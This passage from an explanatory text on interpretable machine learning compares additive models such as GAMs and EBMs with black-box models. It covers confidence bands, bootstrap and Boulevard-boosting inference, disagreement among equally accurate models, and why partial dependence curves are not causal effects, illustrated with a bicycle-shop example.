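You can't tell from published averages how much accuracy an additive model will lose on a particular table. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of data sets. On Friedman's garnets, the additive models achieved only about three quarters to four fifths of the six-leaf models' improvement over a constant guess. Billa and colleagues tried to use features of the data, such as the number of rows and how linear the relationship was, to predict which interpretable method would do best. This worked for numeric outcomes but not for yes-or-no outcomes.

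The paper on pitfalls recommends measuring models of different complexity side by side. In practice, this could mean the following:

1. Divide the rows into five parts, and test each model on one part after training it on the other four. Repeat until every part has served as the test. If the model will forecast the future, test it on later rows than those used for training.
2. Train a linear model, an EBM with its interactions setting at zero, an EBM with pair terms, and at least one strong unrestricted model. For a small table, include a foundation model.
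3. Give each model a similar amount of tuning, and use only the training rows to choose its settings.
4. Compare the errors on the same test rows.

The drop in error from the linear model to the plain EBM shows how much accuracy improves when each feature's effect can be a curve instead of a straight line. The next drop, to the EBM with pair terms, shows how much the selected pairs add. Any remaining gap to the unrestricted model may come from interactions among three or more features, pairs that the EBM left out, or a better training method. The analyst can check whether the training method is responsible by repeating Friedman's experiment, training the same boosted-tree program with two-leaf trees and then with larger ones.

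Tuning matters more for some models than others. When Liyanage and Thayasivam searched for better EBM settings, the AUC changed by less than 0.002 on all three of their data sets, though training on the income data became about nine times as fast. InterpretML's tuning guide suggests trying 20 "inner bags", which means averaging over more subsamples during training. This can improve accuracy but takes much longer.

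On a small data set, chance variation in scores can easily be larger than the differences between models. Liyanage and Thayasivam's EBM scored 0.887 on the heart-disease data with default settings, while the developers reported 0.898. That 0.011 difference between two runs of the same method is more than three times the EBM's lead over logistic regression. In Koike's Titanic results, each EBM's AUC varied by about 0.04 from one test part to another, while pair terms improved the average by 0.008. Some test parts are harder than others for every model, so it is better to subtract one model's score from the other's within each part and check whether the differences are consistent.

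The measure of accuracy should match the decision the model informs. In the card-fraud experiment, tuning raised the EBM's average AUC slightly, from 0.9828 to 0.9832. But in the reported test results, the tuned model caught 93 of 123 frauds with 13 false alarms, while the untuned one caught 97 with 10. Those counts would matter to a bank that blocks payments at a fixed threshold. The AUC would matter more if investigators worked down a list from the most suspicious payment.

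An overall average can also hide a large error in a small group. Suppose a GAM is as accurate as a black box for 98% of patients, but its typical error is twice as large for the other 2%, who have an unusual combination of conditions. Its typical error over all patients would be only 3% higher than the black box's. Comparing the two models separately for groups where experts expect an interaction would reveal the problem, if the test data contain enough of those patients.

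## Whether an exact curve is a reliable one

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner has compared several models and found that a GAM forecasts as well as any of them. Its temperature curve is exact, so anyone can reproduce the forecasts from it. But another year of records would have given a different curve, and another program trained on the same records might have too, even though each curve would have been exact for its own model. Before relying on a curve, the owner needs to know how much it depends on the sample and the program, and whether it predicts what will happen if the shop changes something.

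### Confidence bands

A confidence band shows how uncertain a curve is because the training data are only a sample. It gives an interval at each point along the horizontal axis. If we drew many new samples and computed a 95% band from each, about 95% of the intervals at a given point should contain the true height there.

For a GAM made of splines, the band comes from a formula. The curve's height at any point is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, Σ wᵢyᵢ, and the weights depend only on the features. If the outcomes vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the height is

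σ × √(Σ wᵢ²),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side. For example, if the height is the average of nine similar days and σ is 3 hires, each weight is 1/9. The standard error is then 1 hire, and the interval extends about 2 hires either side.

With several features, the weights for one curve also depend on the other features, so concurvity widens the band. When only ten of the shop's 1,000 days separated the effect of heat from that of holidays, the typical error was 0.95 hires. The interval for the temperature effect would extend 1.9 hires on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.4 if the features were independent.

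Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, trace the theory of such bands back to work on smoothing splines in 1983. It doesn't cover ordinary EBMs. The outcomes determine where each tree splits, so the weights themselves change with the outcomes. EBMs use the bootstrap instead:

1. Draw rows at random from the training data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original.
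2. Train the model on this sample and draw its curve.
3. Repeat this a hundred times or more.
4. At each point on the axis, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves.

*Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values* (Cook, Gupton and colleagues, 2021) uses the same steps for PDPs. Retraining the model each time is essential. Changing only the rows in the average would miss the differences between trained models, which caused most of the PDP's variance in the simulations described earlier.

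Cook and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 artificial rows in which the outcome was a linear function of four features plus noise. The table gives the average slope of each PDP, with its bootstrap standard error in brackets.

| True slope | Linear regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 (0.01) | 0.62 (0.28) |
| -2 | -2.01 (0.01) | -1.55 (0.51) |
| 10 | 10.02 (0.01) | 8.68 (1.45) |
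| 0 | 0.00 (0.01) | -0.01 (0.10) |

For linear regression, the bootstrap gave nearly the same standard errors as the textbook formula (0.012 and 0.013). For the boosted trees, the bands correctly showed that the first three features mattered and the fourth did not. But the slopes for those three features were all too shallow on average, because the trees' curves flattened near the ends of each feature's range. Models retrained on new samples tend to flatten in the same places, so a bootstrap band can surround a curve that is systematically wrong.

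The band can also be narrow when the model has divided an effect between features arbitrarily. In the town whose offices close for the hot season, the records show only that hot holidays have 10 more hires than cold working days. A boosted GAM with tiny steps would attribute about 5 of those hires to temperature and about 5 to the holiday. It would split them the same way on every bootstrap sample, so the band would have almost no width, even though a temperature effect of 0 or 10 would fit the records equally well.

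### A formula for boosted models

Fang and colleagues modify boosting so that a formula for the standard error applies again. Ordinary boosting adds a small multiple of each new tree to the model. Their version keeps an average of all the trees so far, a technique known as Boulevard regularization. After round b, the curve for a feature is

(b - 1)/b × old curve + λ/b × new tree,

where λ is the learning rate. By round 200, a new tree has a weight of at most half a percent, so the curve settles down.

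The curve settles too low, but by a known factor. Suppose the true effect of a hot day is 4 hires and the curve currently gives c. The next tree fits the remaining 4 - c, so the average stops changing when c = λ(4 - c), or c = 4λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the curve gives 2 hires, and the procedure doubles it at the end. A second version avoids this shrinkage by leaving out a feature's own curve when it calculates the errors for that feature's next tree.

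With enough rounds, the curve is again a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights that depend on how often rows share a leaf. The researchers prove that as the number of rows grows, the error at each point approaches a normal distribution, so the intervals contain the true height at about their stated rate. They also prove that using eight times as many rows roughly halves the typical error, the best possible rate when the only thing known about the true curve is a limit on its steepness.

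These guarantees assume that the true relationship is additive and that the random variation is equally large everywhere. The first version, at its faster learning rates, also assumes essentially no concurvity, while the second needs only that the features are sufficiently distinct. Both also assume that the outcomes used to set the trees' predictions played no part in choosing the splits, although the researchers say the method usually works well without this.

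The assumption of additivity matters most here. If hires followed model B, with its opposite slopes for working days and holidays, more records would narrow the band around a GAM's temperature curve, but the curve would still be wrong for both types of day.

Fang and colleagues compared their second version with a bootstrapped EBM on 1,000 rows of artificial additive data. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the target value.

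| | Typical error | Coverage | Interval width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, bootstrapped EBM | 0.51 | 29% | 0.39 | 26 |
| 5 features, new method | 0.66 | 95% | 2.61 | 3 |
| 20 features, bootstrapped EBM | 0.58 | 51% | 0.80 | 43 |
| 20 features, new method | 1.00 | 95% | 3.90 | 12 |

The new intervals had the right coverage, while the bootstrap intervals were far too narrow. But the new model was less accurate, with errors 29% larger for 5 features and 72% larger for 20. An analyst who prefers the ordinary EBM's forecasts can't use the new bands with it, because they belong to a different model. The coverage figures are for the model as a whole, so they don't show how poorly bootstrap bands around individual curves would perform. In a separate simulation with four features, the researchers report good coverage for the new method's individual curves.

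On three of four real data sets with about 100 features, the new method's error was within 4% of the EBM's. On the fourth, the published errors are 0.142 for the new method and 0.013 for the EBM, a gap so large that one of the figures may be a misprint. The new method trained 11 to 130 times as fast as an ordinary EBM. The theory doesn't yet cover yes-or-no outcomes, or pair terms that share a feature with a curve, so it couldn't be used to calculate bands for the pneumonia model.

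### Equally accurate models with different curves

A band shows how the results of one training procedure vary, but another procedure can give a curve well outside it. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained GAMs with several programs on ten data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The four best were the EBM without pair terms, XGBoost with single-split trees, splines, and FLAM, a method that penalizes changes in a curve's height. Their average AUCs were between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves often disagreed.

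One data set was used to predict which of 6,172 defendants in Florida would reoffend. A variant of the EBM that always adds its next tree to the most useful feature had an AUC of 0.745, and the spline GAM had 0.743. Yet the EBM variant's curve for race was almost flat, while the spline GAM's showed a large effect. For the length of a defendant's stay, FLAM's curve was flat and the spline GAM's rose steeply.

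All of these curves are exact. A flat curve for race shows that the model doesn't use race directly, but the model may have assigned the effect of race to correlated features. An auditor who saw only that curve could wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial bias. Chang and colleagues therefore prefer models that spread effects over many features when the aim is to find bias.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which curve to believe. In census data on income, removing race from the EBM raised its loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by only 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for the 311 people in one minority group.

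Programs also differ in the shapes of curve they can produce. In records of intensive-care patients, a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen was often missing for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM and FLAM curves both drop sharply at 332, which reveals the substitution. The spline curve can't drop so suddenly, so it bends over a wide range and underestimates the risk of other patients in that range.

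For blood pressure, the EBM's curve dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. That is medically plausible, but the dips could also come from the way trees fit these data. In another experiment, they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a GAM with known curves. The tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, even when the true blood-pressure curve was a smooth spline.

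In these artificial tests, each program tended to do best when its own kind of model had generated the outcomes. Chang and colleagues scored the programs from 0 to 100 on how well they recovered the true curves in the worst case. FLAM averaged 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35, although all four were nearly equally accurate on the real data. The researchers recommend tree-based GAMs after combining six criteria. Caruana, one of the researchers, helped develop the EBM, but it did only slightly better than splines on this test.

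When two accurate GAMs disagree about a feature, their accuracy isn't enough to choose between the curves. The feature may still have an effect, and one curve may be more credible than the other. The models may have divided a combined effect differently among correlated features, in which case the sums of those features' curves should still agree. Or one model may have smoothed over a real jump, which an analyst can check by examining the rows around it. Curves that agree can also be wrong, because the models were fitted to the same records and lack the same missing features.

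PDPs vary between models in the same way. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, trained three kinds of black-box model to predict the fuel economy of 398 cars. The PDPs for acceleration all showed a small effect, but its direction differed between models.

A Rashomon set is a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) drew PDPs across such a set in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*. They used 34,646 answers to a short questionnaire about anxiety and depression that a university laboratory in Brazil collected through social media. They trained a random forest on each of 100 bootstrap samples, drew its PDPs, and plotted the average with a 95% band. The effects of age, sex and education were consistent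 across the forests, and the predicted risk peaked in the early morning.

A Rashomon set normally includes every model whose error is within a small margin of the best. Cavus and colleagues use retrained forests instead, so their bands are essentially the same as those of Cook and colleagues. These bands show that the curves are stable for random forests, but a spline GAM or a neural network might produce different ones.

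Even a stable curve can be easy to misread. The questionnaire asks about symptoms over the previous two weeks, so filling it in at 5 a.m. can hardly have caused most of them. More likely, people who are awake and online at that hour are more anxious or depressed to begin with.

### When a curve predicts the effect of a change

Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for a PDP is the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causes from ordinary records. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula gives the average outcome if somebody sets a feature to the value v:

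E[Y | do(xj = v)] = Σ E[Y | xj = v, r] × P(r).

Here "do" marks a deliberate change, r stands for the values of the other features, and the sum runs over all combinations of those values. If the model's prediction F(v, r) equals the true average E[Y | xj = v, r], the right-hand side is the PDP.

The formula gives a causal effect only under certain conditions. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* states two that apply to any adjustment of this kind:

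1. None of the other features is a consequence of the feature of interest.
2. The other features block every back-door path, meaning every route that links the feature of interest to the outcome through something that influences the feature.

Zhao (2024) adds in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* that each value of the feature must be possible for every kind of row. If the shop has no records of hot working days, no adjustment can make up for the missing data.

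These conditions concern the world, not the model's output. If we overwrite the temperature column and run the model again, the predictions change only because we overwrote it, so a PDP always gives the average effect of overwriting the column on the predictions.

To see how both kinds of curve can fail, suppose the shop offers a discount on half of all days, mostly when it rains. Its table has columns for discounts and the type of day but not for rain. Ignoring the type of day, which is unrelated to the other two, the true averages are:

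| Average hires | No discount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 13 | 15 |
| Rainy day | 7 | 9 |
| Share of days with rain | 20% | 80% |
| Average in the records | 11.8 | 10.2 |

The discount adds 2 hires in any weather. But in a GAM trained on the shop's table, it *reduces* predicted hires by 1.6, and the PDP of an unrestricted model falls by the same amount. Both curves show their models' behavior accurately, and both models forecast as well as possible without data on the rain. If the owner stops the discounts to gain 1.6 hires per day, the shop will lose 2 hires on each day that would have had a discount.

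More data would make the owner more confident in the mistake. With 1,000 days and random variation of 3 hires, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about -2.1 to -1.1. Retraining the model a hundred times, or switching from a GAM to a neural network, would give much the same estimate. The asthma curve in the pneumonia data had the same flaw, because the records had no column for the extra care that asthmatic patients received.

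Adding a column for rain would correct the discount's curve to +2. But adding every available column can distort the curve. Suppose the discount works entirely by increasing the morning's online bookings. If bookings are also a feature, the discount's curve will be flat, because the discount doesn't help predict hires once bookings are included. Even a column recorded before the discount can create a false association between discounts and hires, if it results from one hidden cause of discounts and a separate hidden cause of hires.

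A curve that holds constant the other features that a change in one feature would affect shows that feature's direct effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that PDPs show direct effects of this kind on a model's output, and proposes a separate plot for total effects, in which the affected features also change.

A feature's direct effect and its total effect can have opposite signs. In the Boston house-price data, prices tend to be higher in districts farther from the main centres of employment. But when Zhao and Hastie trained a random forest on the data, its PDP showed predicted prices falling as distance increased, with most of the fall very close to the centres. They suggest that people pay more to live near work if everything else is equal, but that central districts have disadvantages such as crime. A buyer comparing two otherwise similar districts needs the direct effect, while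 someone asking how location affects prices overall needs the total effect.

Zhao and Hastie also examined air pollution in these districts. The PDPs of three models were roughly flat up to a high level of pollution, where the predicted price dropped. Reading this drop as the effect of pollution requires assuming that pollution doesn't influence any other feature. They consider the assumption reasonable, but one of the features is the share of lower-class residents, and pollution could affect who chooses to live in a district. They say that further investigation is needed to determine whether the drop is causal, and that PDPs should suggest hypotheses rather than replace experiments or carefully designed studies.

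A GAM's curve is the PDP of the GAM, apart from a constant, so it is reliable only under the same conditions as any other PDP. If the features are correlated, the true relationship must also be additive. In the earlier example, where the outcome was x1x2 and the features had a correlation of 0.9, the best additive model gave x1 a curve shaped like a parabola. If nothing else influences the outcome, setting x1 to any single value in every row leaves the average outcome at zero, so the PDP of an accurate unrestricted model would correctly be flat. The GAM's curve would show the GAM exactly but be wrong about x1's effect on the outcome, even with no missing features.

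### How people read the curves

A reliable curve can still lead to a bad decision if people misread it. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, only a third of the people who saw five additive curves correctly calculated the effect of a temperature change, a task that takes one subtraction.

The curves in that experiment had the same form as a GAM's, so the results are some evidence of how people read GAMs. The experiment didn't compare GAM curves with PDPs, so it doesn't show whether people read GAM curves more safely. It also didn't test whether a confidence band makes readers more cautious.

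A better experiment could show two groups the same pair of curves for temperature and type of day, and ask both for the forecast on a hot working day. One group would be told that the curves come from a GAM, and the other that they are PDPs of a black box. The first group can calculate the answer, 9 hires. The correct response for the second group is that the plots don't determine the forecast, because models A and B have the same PDPs but predict 9 and 5. If most of the second group answered 9 anyway, that would show that people read PDPs as if the model were additive.

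A second question could be what would happen if the shop stopped its discounts. Neither group should answer it from the curves alone. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* describes business researchers who made this kind of mistake, so trained people do make it, but the paper doesn't show how often a doctor or a shop owner would.

Guides for practitioners warn against reading these curves as causal. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend PDPs to clinical researchers who ask, "How does changing one variable affect predicted risk across patients?", but add that explanations of predictive models describe associations rather than causes. The word "predicted" marks that distinction in the question, but a busy doctor could easily miss it.
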